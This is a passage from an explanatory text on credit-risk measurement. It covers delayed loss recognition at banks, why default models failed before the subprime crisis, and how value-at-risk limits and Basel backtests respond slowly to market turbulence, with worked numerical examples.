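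KBRA's *Private Credit* (2026) shows how quickly borrowers can get into trouble before any default. In 2024 KBRA judged 5% of 1,903 borrowers to be at elevated risk, although those borrowers were all still paying. Of the 79 at-risk borrowers it reviewed during 2025, 51 needed support from lenders or owners to avoid a likely payment default, and 25 restructured their finances or missed a payment. A default rate computed at the first assessment would have included none of the 79.

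Hamilton also thinks conditions helped earlier exchanges succeed. Lenders were patient after the pandemic partly because they expected interest rates to fall, and borrowers could still refinance. In October 2026 the Federal Reserve kept its main rate at 3.75–4.00%, and two of the twelve voters wanted to raise it, according to Goodwin's *Debt Download* (2026). Many companies that restructured in 2025 will therefore spend their riskiest two years with expensive debt.

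### Out-of-date ratings at banks

A lender can also recognise risk late without changing a loan's terms, by not updating its internal rating. In *No News is Bad News*, Hughes and Nichols (2025) studied this at the Federal Reserve with data on large US banks' commercial property loans for shops, offices, apartments and industrial buildings. Each bank reports its own estimate of the probability that a loan will default within a year, along with the building's latest operating income (income after running costs).

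Hughes and Nichols measured how stale that information was by counting the quarters since the date of the latest income figure. If a bank's newest figure is for the end of 2017, it is two quarters stale in the second quarter of 2018 and three quarters stale in the third. Before the pandemic the average was about four quarters, because most owners report once a year. After 2022 it rose by nearly one more quarter.

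Banks responded promptly to new income figures. In the quarter the figures arrived, the chance of a downgrade rose by 4 percentage points from its usual 13%, and the chance of an upgrade rose by 6 points from 12%. Banks responded much less when no new figures came. When Hughes and Nichols compared each loan with itself over time, each extra quarter without new figures went with a default risk 0.05 percentage points higher, but banks were no more likely to downgrade the loan, and perhaps slightly less likely. An owner whose building is losing tenants can therefore keep a good rating for longer by not reporting.

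After the oil price fell by more than half in late 2014, though, the banks did monitor property loans more closely in cities that depended heavily on oil and gas. When interest rates rose, they did the same for floating-rate loans, whose borrowers had to pay more. Hughes and Nichols suggest that some slowness may even be efficient, since closer monitoring costs money and may annoy good customers.

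### Euro-area banks and rising bankruptcies

The best evidence against widespread delay in recording losses comes from the European Central Bank. Corporate bankruptcies in the euro area have risen above their pre-pandemic level, while the non-performing share of banks' corporate loans has stayed near its historical low. Bednarek, Coulier and colleagues (2026), in *Rising bankruptcies, resilient loan books*, found several explanations for this difference besides banks hiding bad loans.

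Pandemic support delayed the failure of some weak firms, but the resulting catch-up in failures had largely ended by 2023. Most of the recent failures were of small firms. Bad-loan ratios rose for small and medium-sized firms, but these firms account for only about 27% of banks' corporate lending. Companies also rely less on bank loans than they used to, so other investors bear some of the losses. Banks also sold or resolved many bad loans, which removed them from the ratio.

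To test for delay directly, Bednarek and colleagues combined AnaCredit, a register of individual bank loans to companies, with company accounts from the Orbis database for 2018 to 2024. For each bank-borrower pair, they recorded whether the bank had moved the loan from performing to non-performing during the year. They estimated how the probability of this depended on the borrower's size, profitability, cash, turnover and debt at the end of that year. They compared each firm with itself in other years and controlled for anything that affected all of a bank's borrowers, or all firms in a country, in a particular year.

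Weaker firms were more likely to have their loans reclassified. A one-point fall in return on assets (profit as a percentage of assets) raised the probability by 1.4 points, and a one-point rise in the debt ratio raised it by 1.5 points. The link was stronger when interest rates were above average. Bednarek and colleagues concluded that banks' classifications reflected borrowers' health within the same year, and found no systematic evidence of delay.

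These results are hard to reconcile with banks ignoring bad news, but they don't rule out partial delay. Even if banks reclassified only half the loans they should, loans to weaker firms would still be more likely to be reclassified. Because the method removes changes that affect a whole bank, it would also miss a bank that became equally lenient towards all its borrowers in one year. Annual data also can't reveal a delay of a few months.

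The same study contains two signs that banks can be late to record losses. Across 19 countries, bad-loan ratios usually rose when output, employment or profits weakened, but this relation broke down in 2020 and 2021, when governments guaranteed loans and many borrowers had payment holidays. In Germany and France, large banks now hold many more loans that they still classify as performing after easing the terms for struggling firms. In the combined data, the average firm with such a loan resembles the average firm with a non-performing one in having less cash, lower profits and more debt than other borrowers. Bednarek and colleagues accept that a persistently large amount of these loans may be a sign that banks are recognising losses late. But bad-loan ratios have risen in both countries since 2023, so banks there are recording at least some of the deterioration.

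## Subprime mortgages: rising house prices hid weaker lending

A borrower who can't afford a mortgage can avoid default if the house has gained value, by selling it or taking out a larger loan against it. Either way, the original lender is repaid in full. Rising house prices can therefore hold down the default rate on poor loans, even if no lender delays recording a loss. This happened with American subprime mortgages before 2007. Researchers still disagree about how much weaker the lending had become and how much of the damage came from the fall in prices.

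A subprime mortgage typically went to a borrower with a damaged credit record, although the label also covered other expensive or unusual loans. By one common measure, subprime loans made up about a quarter of new American home-purchase mortgages in 2005 and 2006, as Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues report in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*. Lenders securitized most of these loans, pooling thousands of mortgages and selling investors the right to the payments.

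### How rising prices prevent defaults

Suppose a household borrows $190,000 to buy a $200,000 house. A year later one of its two earners loses a job, and it can no longer keep up the payments. Selling a house costs 6% of its price, and lenders will lend up to 95% of a house's value. If we ignore the small part of the debt that the household has already repaid, its choices depend on what has happened to prices:

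| Change in price | Value of house | Sale proceeds after costs | Left after repaying the loan | Largest new loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 10% | $220,000 | $206,800 | $16,800 | $209,000 |
| None | $200,000 | $188,000 | −$2,000 | $190,000 |
| Down 10% | $180,000 | $169,200 | −$20,800 | $171,000 |

If prices have risen, the household can sell and keep $16,800. It can also refinance, replacing the old loan with a larger one, and use the extra $19,000 to make payments for a while. If prices haven't changed, it needs to find $2,000 to sell. If they have fallen, it would need more than $20,000 to sell, and no lender will refinance the debt, so it will probably default. The household's chance of losing a job and the care the lender took in checking it were the same in all three cases.

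Refinancing doesn't make the household any more able to pay. The household now owes $209,000 on one income, and will need house prices to rise again before the extra cash runs out. If they do, it can refinance a second time. Each lender except the last will record a loan repaid early and in full.

The default rate for loans can be much lower than the default rate for households. Gerardi and colleagues showed this by comparing loan-level data, which follow each mortgage separately, with ownership-level data, which follow a household for as long as it owns the house. If a household refinances three times and then loses its home, the loan-level data contain three successes and one default, while the ownership-level data contain only one failure.

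More than half of securitized subprime mortgages replaced an existing mortgage with a larger one, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Ten Myths about Subprime Mortgages* (2009). But refinancing wasn't in itself a sign of a bad loan. Of the loans made in 2006, 17% of those used to refinance and take out cash defaulted within a year, compared with 23% of those used to buy a house.

A vintage table doesn't correct for changes in house prices, because it counts loans that borrowers repaid by refinancing as good ones. A vintage made just before a price boom will look better than an identical one made just before a slump.

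### Loan quality after adjustment for house prices

In *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, Demyanyk and Van Hemert studied records of individual securitized subprime mortgages made between 2001 and 2007 to find out how the loans would have performed without rising house prices. They counted a loan as delinquent once it was at least 60 days late or had reached foreclosure, the process by which a lender takes the house. They first plotted the share of each year's loans that had become delinquent by each month after they were made.

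The Cleveland Fed reports that about 10% of subprime loans made between 2001 and 2005 were delinquent or in default within a year, and that the share jumped to about 20% for loans made in 2006 and 2007. Because loans made in 2001 were among the worst, someone who looked only at these raw rates at the end of 2005 could have concluded that subprime lending had improved since 2001.

Demyanyk and Van Hemert then adjusted the rates with a duration model, which estimates how likely a loan is to become delinquent for the first time in a given month, if it hasn't done so already. Theirs works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

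odds of first delinquency at age a = B(a) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

B(a) gives the usual odds for a loan of that age. Each x is a fact about the loan or its surroundings, and each β measures how strongly that fact raises or lowers the odds. The facts include the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the house's value, the interest rate, how thoroughly the lender documented the borrower's income, and changes in local house prices and unemployment since the borrower took out the loan. The estimated βs make it possible to calculate what each vintage's delinquency rate would have been if these facts had been the same for all vintages.

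Suppose two vintages of loans both have a delinquency rate of 10%, but house prices were flat for one and rose by 15% for the other. If a 15% rise halves the odds of delinquency, the second vintage's odds would have been 2 to 9 in a flat market instead of 1 to 9. Adjusting for house prices would therefore raise its delinquency rate from 10% to about 18%.

Adjusting for house price growth moved the 2001 vintage of subprime loans from among the worst to the best, and showed that every later vintage through 2007 was worse than the one before it. House prices had risen fastest between 2003 and 2005, so the loans made around then had benefited most from refinancing and easy sales. Demyanyk and Van Hemert found that loan quality had been falling even when they used only data available at the end of 2005, before the crisis.

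The sharp deterioration of 2006 and 2007 appeared in loans with fixed and adjustable rates, in purchases and refinancings, and in loans with full and partial documentation. The Cleveland Fed explains that fixed-rate loans seemed safer to many people at the time partly because of the loans' age. Lenders had been making fewer fixed-rate loans each year, so a large stock of older loans that were performing well diluted the defaults on new ones. This was the reverse of the growing lender described earlier, where young loans diluted the defaults of older ones. When loans were compared by year of origination, first-year delinquency had risen since 2003 at least as steeply among fixed-rate loans as among adjustable-rate loans.

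The decline in adjusted quality is harder to explain. The model already allowed for credit scores, loan sizes and documentation, so the decline must have come from something else. Lenders may have been choosing borrowers who were worse in ways the data didn't record. The model may also not have fully captured the effect of house prices, or may have left out some other change in the economy. To separate loan quality from economic conditions, Demyanyk and Van Hemert must assume that those conditions affect borrowers through the variables they measured, chiefly house prices and unemployment.

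The people who securitized the loans seem to have noticed some of the deterioration. In the Cleveland Fed's article, Demyanyk writes that they appeared to be adjusting mortgage interest rates for it. She concludes that the timing and size of the crisis surprised them more than the crisis itself. But interest rates high enough to cover a gradual rise in defaults could still be too low if nearly all borrowers lost the option of refinancing at once.

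### Weaker loans or falling prices?

Gerardi and colleagues put much more weight on the fall in house prices. They agree that the loans made in 2005 and 2006 were riskier than earlier ones. Borrowers had put less of their own money into their houses, and the data that investors saw partly concealed this. Loans that combined a small down payment with incomplete documents performed especially badly. But most of these risks had existed for years in loans that performed well, and Gerardi and colleagues judge the change in the mix of loans "too slight to explain the huge increase in defaults."

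Loans made in 2006 defaulted more often, on average, than loans in the riskiest category made in 2004. So even if lenders in 2006 had made only loans in that category, and those loans had performed like the ones from 2004, the default rate would have been lower.

The comparison rules out a change in the recorded mix of loans as the main cause, but lending could still have weakened in ways the records didn't capture. If lenders had stopped checking whether a borrower's job was secure, loans in every recorded category would have become riskier, and the 2006 loans could have done worse than even the riskiest 2004 category. Gerardi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in discussing why their own models often predicted too few defaults. They wrote that the cause could be either an unrecorded decline in lending standards or a poor estimate of how sharply foreclosures rise when prices fall,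 and that no existing research had been able to tell the two apart.

Many subprime mortgages had an interest rate that stayed fixed for two years and then adjusted, often upwards. Many commentators also blamed the defaults on the resulting jump in payments, but Gerardi and colleagues cite two studies that found that the great majority of defaults on these loans came long before the first adjustment.

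In the example above, the fall in house prices and the household's weak finances both caused the default, in the ordinary sense of the word. The household would have repaid its loan if prices had risen, and a household with secure jobs and some savings could have kept paying even after a fall. As with the lender who relaxed its standards during ten good years, there is no unique way to divide the blame between the two causes. Demyanyk therefore goes too far in arguing, in the Cleveland Fed's article, that falling house prices "only revealed the problems" with subprime loans and didn't cause the defaults.

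The decline in loan quality was measurable by the end of 2005, before house prices fell, so falling prices can't explain it. They are, however, the better explanation for the size of the losses in 2007 and 2008. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Subprime Defaults Largely Tied to Home Prices* (2015), a later study comparing loans made in 2003 with those made in 2006 and 2007 also attributed most of the difference to prices.

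Looser lending may also have affected house prices. It lets more people bid for houses, and when borrowers default, the foreclosed houses add to the number for sale. Gerardi and colleagues took no position on whether lending standards had driven the boom, but assumed that no single lender thought its own loans could affect prices, even if lenders together were helping to push them up.

### What analysts predicted for a fall in prices

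Investors could have been wrong in two ways. They could have misjudged how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, or they could have misjudged where prices were going. Gerardi and colleagues wrote this as

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

where f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. The growth of foreclosures over time (df/dt) is their sensitivity to prices (df/dp) multiplied by the change in prices (dp/dt). In the terms used for the record at the start, df/dp describes how the loss rate r changes with conditions, and expectations about dp/dt correspond to the probabilities p(c).

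The first kind of mistake seems likely, since almost all subprime loans dated from 1998 to 2004, when house prices didn't fall. To see what an analyst could have learned, Gerardi and colleagues built models using only data through 2004. They then entered the actual house prices after 2004 into the models, as though the analyst had known them in advance.

The researchers used two sets of data. One was a loan-level database that the industry relied on heavily, though it had little information on loans made before 1999. The other was an ownership-level record of Massachusetts homebuyers that went back to the late 1980s and included a period of falling house prices. As far as the researchers could tell, the industry hadn't used it much. Given the house prices that actually occurred, the models forecast a large increase in foreclosures from 2007. The forecast from the loan-level data was too low,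 partly because those data counted each refinancing as a success.

Data from a rising market could help analysts predict defaults in a falling one because households in the same town at the same time had different amounts of equity, which is the value of the house minus the debt on it. Someone who had bought recently with a tiny down payment had almost none, while a neighbour who had bought years earlier had plenty. Comparing such households shows how default depends on equity, and a fall in prices reduces equity. Analysts still had to assume that the pattern would continue at equity levels below those in the data, but they could make a better forecast than the average default rate from the years of rising prices.

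Analysts at investment banks had estimated the effect of a price fall quite well. In August 2005 one large bank published a report on a typical pool of that year's subprime loans. The bank predicted losses of 17% in a "meltdown", its term for house prices falling by 5% over the life of the deal. When Gerardi and colleagues wrote their paper, market prices for securities backed by such loans implied that investors expected final losses of 18.3%.

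But the bank gave the meltdown a probability of only 5%. It gave a probability of 50% to a 5% rise in prices and 15% to an 11% rise. The meltdown, with its 17% loss, therefore added only 0.85 percentage points to the expected loss. At a probability of 50%, it would have added 8.5 points. The expected loss on the same loans depended heavily on a probability that nobody could estimate from the loans' performance.

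A single fall in prices can't show that 5% was unreasonable, since events with that probability do sometimes happen. Economists in 2005 were divided over whether American houses were overvalued, and Gerardi and colleagues didn't try to settle who had the better case. Investors who held many such pools and relied on the average are easier to criticise. House prices affect all borrowers at once, so the pools would fail together, and spreading money across a hundred of them would give little protection. Gerardi and colleagues cite research by Musto and Souleles, which found that an investor in a portfolio of consumer loans needs to know how far borrowers default at the same time, as well as the default rate.

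On this account, investors understood the loans but misjudged the housing market. Gerardi and colleagues therefore doubted the common view that investors lost money because they couldn't properly assess loans that other firms had made.

### When lenders sell the loans they make

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) came to a different conclusion about the investors' models in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, arguing that securitization changed the relation between a borrower's recorded characteristics and the chance of default. Lenders securitized about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

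They distinguish hard information, which a lender can pass on and a buyer of the loan can verify, from soft information, which the buyer can't verify. A credit score is hard information. A loan officer's impression that an applicant may soon lose their job, or that an appraiser has inflated a house's value, is soft. Collecting soft information takes time, but a lender that keeps its loans benefits because fewer of them default. A lender that sells its loans doesn't benefit, because the buyer pays according to the score and the other reported figures.

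Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and want the same loan. Eighty have a 5% chance of default, and the other 20, whose jobs are insecure, have a 40% chance. A careful lender interviews everyone and turns the 20 away, so 5% of its loans default. A lender that plans to sell its loans skips the interviews and accepts all 100. Its default rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. A model fitted to the careful lender's loans would predict 5% for both lenders, because the two groups of borrowers look identical in the data.

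Rajan and colleagues set this out in a mathematical model in which the lender has to keep some share of its loans. Collecting soft information is worth the cost only if the share it sells stays below a certain level. Above that level, the lender stops collecting it, and investors in the model know this and pay less for the loans. But anyone who applies an old statistical formula to the new loans will predict too few defaults.

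Rajan and colleagues tested the idea on securitized subprime loans made from 1997 to 2006, looking first at how lenders set interest rates. Two borrowers with the same credit score and down payment should get similar rates if the lender uses only reported data, but may get quite different rates if it also uses soft information. To measure how closely rates followed the reported data, they used R², the share of the variation in interest rates explained by credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the size of the loan as a percentage of the house's value). R² rose from about 3% in 1997 to almost 50% in 2006.

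Lenders could also have produced that rise by trusting credit scores more as the scores improved with accumulating data on subprime borrowers. But better scores should have made defaults easier to predict, and defaults became harder to predict. Cheaper funding is another possible explanation, because it lets lenders accept riskier people at every score. But lenders would then have charged the riskier people more, which should have widened the spread of rates at each score. The spread narrowed instead, and did so fastest among borrowers with low scores, for whom a lender's private judgement matters most.

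To test the default predictions, Rajan and colleagues then fitted a model to loans made between 1997 and 2000, when lenders securitized about 35% of subprime loans on average. They used it to predict how many loans made from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years. The model used credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate and loan type, with separate estimates for loans with full and low documentation. Rating agencies used similar models.

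The model predicted too few defaults in every year, and the error grew. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than the model had predicted. Falling house prices can't easily account for that error. The national index didn't fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007, so most of these loans had been through two years of higher prices when the researchers counted defaults. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, for whom soft information would have been most useful.

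Rajan and colleagues ran a placebo test to see whether the model would also fail when securitization hadn't changed much. They fitted the model to low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 and predicted defaults among those made in 1999, then added the 1999 loans and predicted defaults for 2000. The average error was close to zero in both years. For loans with full documentation, it was close to zero in 1999 and 1.8 points in 2000, still far less than in later years.

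The placebo is reassuring, but it isn't a perfect match for the main test. It predicts one year ahead, while the main test applies a model from the 1990s to loans made as late as 2006. Many things besides securitization changed in those six years. The researchers therefore ran a tougher test with a rolling window, in which they refitted the model every year to all the loans made up to then. They also gave it the change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. The average errors for the last two vintages were:

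| Vintage | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Rolling window | Rolling window and future house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 points | 8.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 2006 | 25.5 points | 15.1 points | 6.1 points |

Rajan and colleagues write that about half of the error remained, meaning half of the error in the middle column, since 4.9 is 59% of 8.3 and 6.1 is 40% of 15.1. Compared with the original model, 33% of the error remained for 2005 and 24% for 2006. These lower percentages don't measure the effect of securitization either, because the rolling window includes loans from years when lenders were already selling most of the loans they made. Refitting the model therefore corrects for some of the change in lending as well as for other changes.

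The remaining error may also include some effect of house prices. Few loans in the earlier data had been through a fall in prices, so the model had to estimate the effect of a fall mainly from differences between fast and slow rises. If defaults increase much more steeply once prices fall, the model will have corrected too little for house prices. Gerardi and colleagues had the same problem with their own models. The problem affects the 2005 and 2006 vintages far more than the earlier ones, where adding house prices made little difference to the errors.

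Rajan and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of house prices from that of lending by comparing loans with low and full documentation. Both kinds were concentrated in largely the same postal areas, so local price falls should have hit both. For loans made from 2003 on, the errors were larger among low-documentation loans, where the lender's own enquiries would have mattered more. The comparison assumes that both groups were equally sensitive to prices, but borrowers without proof of income may well have been less able to cope with a fall. However, the difference persisted when the researchers included house prices for each group separately.

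All of these figures come from the 2009 draft. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, *Journal of Financial Economics*, 2015), also finds that a model from the low-securitization period systematically predicted too few defaults in the later period. It adds that interest rates became worse predictors of default as securitization increased. If lenders were no longer using their private knowledge to set the rate, the rate would contain less information about the borrower.

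### The Lucas critique

Rajan and colleagues describe their result as an example of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated from people's past behaviour may not hold after a policy change, because people adjust to the new incentives.

Suppose a regulator finds that borrowers with credit scores above 620 rarely default, and lets banks hold less capital against loans to those borrowers. Banks now have a reason to find as many borrowers as they can with scores just above 620, and less reason to check anything else about them. The default rate at that score rises. The regulator's finding was correct, but it described loans that banks made before the score affected how much capital they had to hold.

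Unlike a fall in house prices, the change Lucas described happens because people respond to how others make decisions. Prices could have fallen whether or not anyone used a default model, and the same borrowers would then have been in trouble. But when investors bought loans based on credit scores and down payments, they gave lenders a reason to stop looking at everything else, and the scores became a worse guide to default. For an analyst who sees only the reported figures, this change is concept shift.

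International capital rules known as Basel II let banks use statistical estimates of default to decide how much capital they need. Rajan and colleagues warned that using a longer loan history, a common remedy for a poor model, could make these estimates worse by mixing loans from periods in which lenders had different incentives. They recommended extra caution after any large change in how lenders operate, until enough loans made under the new arrangements have aged.

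Rating agencies don't seem to have guarded against the extra defaults that the old model missed. Rajan and colleagues looked at how much protection the top-rated securities had, meaning the losses that other investors would bear first. If the agencies had foreseen the extra defaults, they should have required more protection for pools in which the old model's errors turned out to be large. The relation between protection and those errors was weak at best. In November 2007 Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

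### Default models after the subprime boom

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, found that the models didn't work better after private securitization of risky mortgages collapsed in about 2008, which suggests that securitization wasn't the main reason they failed. Their data covered mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, including loans that lenders had kept and safer loans that they had sold to government-backed companies. They fitted models to loans from some years and predicted serious delinquency within two years for loans made in others. Both traditional regression models and machine learning models could be very inaccurate, even for loans made after 2008.

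Kiefer and Mayock therefore find securitization an unsatisfying explanation. They suggest instead that the relationship between the facts on a loan application and what later happens to the borrower changes from year to year. A house bought with a small down payment usually gained value afterwards if it was bought in 2003 and lost value if it was bought in 2006. A model fitted to either year's loans using only the down payment will therefore misestimate the risk of a small one.

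Their evidence shows that default models can fail without securitization, but it doesn't show that securitization was harmless in the early 2000s. Rajan and colleagues had found that their model still made errors when given future house prices, and that these errors were concentrated among the borrowers for whom careful checks mattered most. General economic instability doesn't obviously explain that pattern. Changing conditions could have affected the models in most periods, while weaker checks added to the errors during the boom.

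The two studies also differ on whether a longer history helps. Kiefer and Mayock found that fitting the traditional models to loans from a mix of good and bad years generally made their predictions more stable, but did little for the machine learning method they tested. One would expect the added stability if the main problem is a change in economic conditions, since a mixed sample contains more of the conditions that may return. A mixed sample would help much less if lenders had changed how they choose borrowers, because loans from earlier booms and slumps would then be a poor guide to current loans.

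## Value-at-risk and the risks taken in calm markets

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies also have to decide how much history to use when they calculate their value-at-risk each day. This is the loss that a bank estimates its portfolio will exceed on only a stated share of days, typically 1%. Banks began to use value-at-risk in the early 1990s, and it became their main measure of trading risk. Regulators also use it to set the capital a bank needs, which is the shareholders' money available to absorb losses. Most estimates rely on recent market movements, so a long calm lowers them, and a bank with a low estimate can take larger positions.

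### Historical simulation

The most common method is historical simulation. A bank takes the changes in market prices on each of the last 250 trading days, about a year, and calculates how much its current portfolio would gain or lose from each day's changes. Since 1% of 250 is 2.5, the third-worst result is roughly the 99% value-at-risk, the amount that losses should not exceed on 99% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception.

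Suppose a bank holds $100 million of shares whose third-worst daily return in the past year was −1.2%. Its value-at-risk is $1.2 million. If it buys another $100 million of the same shares, the figure doubles to $2.4 million that evening, before any loss has occurred. A default rate might take years to respond to a similar change. Value-at-risk uses the current exposure, x* in the formula for the future rate, but still uses the past mix of conditions.

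*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large US banks, three of which used standard historical simulation. The banks used one to five years of historical data, about three on average. Some added new market data daily and others only once a quarter.

### When volatility rises

Suppose a portfolio's daily returns follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, and their standard deviation, or volatility, has been 0.5% for a year. Normally distributed returns fall more than 2.326 standard deviations below their average on 1% of days, so the one-day value-at-risk at 99% confidence is 2.326 × 0.5% = 1.16% of the portfolio.

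Volatility then jumps to 2%. A loss of 1.16% is now 0.58 standard deviations, so losses exceed the limit on about 28% of days.

The limit rises as turbulent days replace calm ones in the 250-day window. If we ignore luck, the limit L after n turbulent days is the loss that 2.5 of the 250 returns should exceed:

n × P(turbulent day's loss > L) + (250 − n) × P(calm day's loss > L) = 2.5

Solving this for different values of n gives:

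| Turbulent days in the window | Limit | Chance of an exception the next day, if turbulence continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16% | 28% |
| 10 | 1.53% | 22% |
| 20 | 2.30% | 12.5% |
| 50 | 3.29% | 5% |
| 125 | 4.11% | 2% |
| 250 | 4.65% | 1% |

From about the twentieth day, the limit is so high that calm days almost never produce a loss that large, and the chance of an exception on day n is 2.5/n. The bank should expect about 11 exceptions in the first year instead of 2.5, more than four of them in the first 20 days.

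If calm returns after that year, turbulent days leave the window one at a time, and the limit goes back through the table's values in reverse order. After 200 calm days it is still 3.29%, more than six times the current volatility. It then falls to 1.16% over the last 50 days. Even a 20-day turbulent spell would keep the limit at twice its calm level for most of the following year.

A longer window makes the response slower. With five years of data, the limit is about the twelfth- or thirteenth-worst of 1,250 returns, and the bank in the example would have about 33 exceptions in the first turbulent year. A long window helps only if it includes an earlier turbulent period.

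### The Basel backtest

A backtest compares a model's past predictions with what happened. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, introduced a simple backtest for value-at-risk. Over 250 trading days, the bank counts how often its daily loss exceeded its value-at-risk. Up to four such losses put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. Under the original rules, a bank in the green zone needed capital of three times its value-at-risk. The multiplier rose in steps through the yellow zone and reached four in the red zone.

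The extra capital gives banks a reason to watch how many exceptions they have. UBS had four in 2021, and under Swiss rules a fifth within twelve months would have raised its capital multiplier, as Risk.net reported in *UBS incurred a VAR breach in Q4*.

The test can easily miss a moderately bad model. If exceptions occur independently, each day with probability p, the chance of exactly k of them in 250 days is

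P(k) = C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up these chances for each zone gives:

| True chance of an exception | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate will land in the green zone 44% of the time. Lowering the boundary would catch more of these models, but it would also penalise more of the correct models, which already leave the green zone about one year in nine.

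These error rates assume that the chance of an exception stays the same all year. The model in the earlier example is correct in the calm year, so it will probably pass. Once turbulence starts, the expected number of exceptions reaches five after about five weeks and ten after about nine months, by which time the bank has already taken the losses.

### Bank losses in 2007 and 2008

The first large wave of exceptions came in the third quarter of 2007, when the market for subprime mortgage securities was collapsing. Risk.net gave counts for several banks in *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*. Some of them used a 95% limit, which losses should exceed on one day in 20. For a quarter of about 63 trading days, the comparison is:

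| Bank | Limit | Exceptions | Expected from a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 7 | 0.6 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 10 | 3.2 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 5 | 3.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | 3.2 |

Lehman's count of exceptions was about what a correct model would have produced, yet Lehman went bankrupt a year later. Risk.net's *Exceptions to the rule* concluded that nobody could have used exceptions to predict which banks would fail. A count of exceptions does not measure their size, and a bank can also fail because its lenders refuse to renew their loans.

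UBS's exceptions that quarter were its first since 1998. A correct 99% limit would have produced more than 20 over those years, so having none was a sign that the limit was too cautious. The Basel test doesn't penalise a bank for having too few. UBS then lost $19 billion on mortgage-backed securities in 2007, according to the finance scholar Philippe Jorion. It reported 29 exceptions for that year and 50 for 2008, and explained in its annual report that a model with a five-year window doesn't respond quickly to higher volatility. The model in the example, which had 33 exceptions, was slow to respond in the same way.

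O'Brien and Szerszen used daily figures that banks had supplied to the Federal Reserve to compare each limit with the next day's profit or loss. Before June 2007, the banks had almost no exceptions, and their limits averaged roughly twice the loss that the banks exceeded on 1% of days. This was partly because the banks' reported trading profits included fees and interest income, which are usually positive, while their limits covered only changes in the value of their positions. Since 2013, the rules have required banks to leave such income out of the backtest.

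From June 2007, losses exceeded the limits on 2.7% to 4% of days at three of the banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. The three banks' limits had more than doubled on average, and O'Brien and Szerszen found that these limits still gave some indication of the size of the next day's gain or loss. The other two banks' limits hardly moved, and averaged no more than 30% of the loss those banks exceeded on 1% of days. Both groups included banks that used historical simulation, so the choice of method doesn't explain the difference.

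Over the calm and turbulent years combined, the rate of exceptions at four of the five banks wasn't significantly different from 1%. An auditor checking only that long-run average would have approved those four banks' models. But almost all the exceptions came during the crisis, when losses were hardest for a bank to absorb.

Campbell, in *The risk of value-at-risk*, reported that value-at-risk estimates rose massively at most large banks during 2008, most sharply in the last quarter. By then the crisis had been going on for more than a year.

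### Models that adapt faster

A GARCH model updates its estimate of volatility every day, giving extra weight to the latest return:

tomorrow's variance = b₀ + b₁ × today's variance + b₂ × (today's unexpected return)²

The bank estimates the three b's from past data. Suppose they are 0.005, 0.9 and 0.08, with returns in percent, and volatility has been 0.5%, so the variance, which is volatility squared, is 0.25. A single 2% loss raises the variance to 0.55 and volatility to 0.74%, which moves the 99% limit from 1.16% to about 1.7%. With historical simulation, the same loss would at most move the limit to what had been the second-worst result. After ten days at 2% volatility, the GARCH limit would be roughly 3.5%, compared with 1.5% for historical simulation.

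O'Brien and Szerszen fitted such a model to each bank's past trading profits. Before the crisis, it produced exceptions on 0.9% of days on average. During the crisis, it produced too many exceptions, but fewer than the banks' own models did, and they did not come in clusters.

But the GARCH model often overreacted to a single very large loss, and the better banks' own limits tracked the size of the next day's gain or loss more closely. Those banks could take their current holdings into account, while the model used only their past profits and losses. It also couldn't show which positions were causing the risk, so a bank couldn't use it to decide which ones to reduce.

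### Stressed value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Regulators responded to the crisis by making banks use data from worse years. In 2009 the Basel Committee added stressed value-at-risk, which a bank calculates by applying the market movements of a bad twelve-month period to its current portfolio. The bank must hold capital against both this figure and ordinary value-at-risk.

In the earlier example, if the turbulent year serves as the stress period, the two figures add up to 1.16% + 4.65% = 5.81% of the portfolio in calm markets and 9.30% after a turbulent year. Their sum rises by 60%, while ordinary value-at-risk quadruples. A bank therefore has to hold more capital while markets are calm, and its requirement rises by a smaller percentage afterwards.

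However, the stress period has to be in the data. If a type of security didn't exist in the last bad year, the bank must guess its losses from those of something similar. Supervisory stress tests, by contrast, can include scenarios that have never occurred.

Expected shortfall was the response to a different weakness of value-at-risk, which marks where the worst 1% of days begins but doesn't depend on how bad those days are. Suppose a trader sells insurance that costs the bank $100 million on one day in 200 and earns a small premium on the rest. The bank loses money on only 0.5% of days, so its 99% value-at-risk is zero. Expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 1% of days. The bank loses $100 million on half of those days, so its expected shortfall is about $50 million.

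The Basel Committee's later rules, first agreed in 2016, base capital on expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 2.5% of days, measured for a stress period. If returns are normally distributed with daily volatility of 0.5%, expected shortfall is 1.17%, almost the same as the 99% value-at-risk of 1.16%. The two measures differ when very large losses are more common than in a normal distribution.

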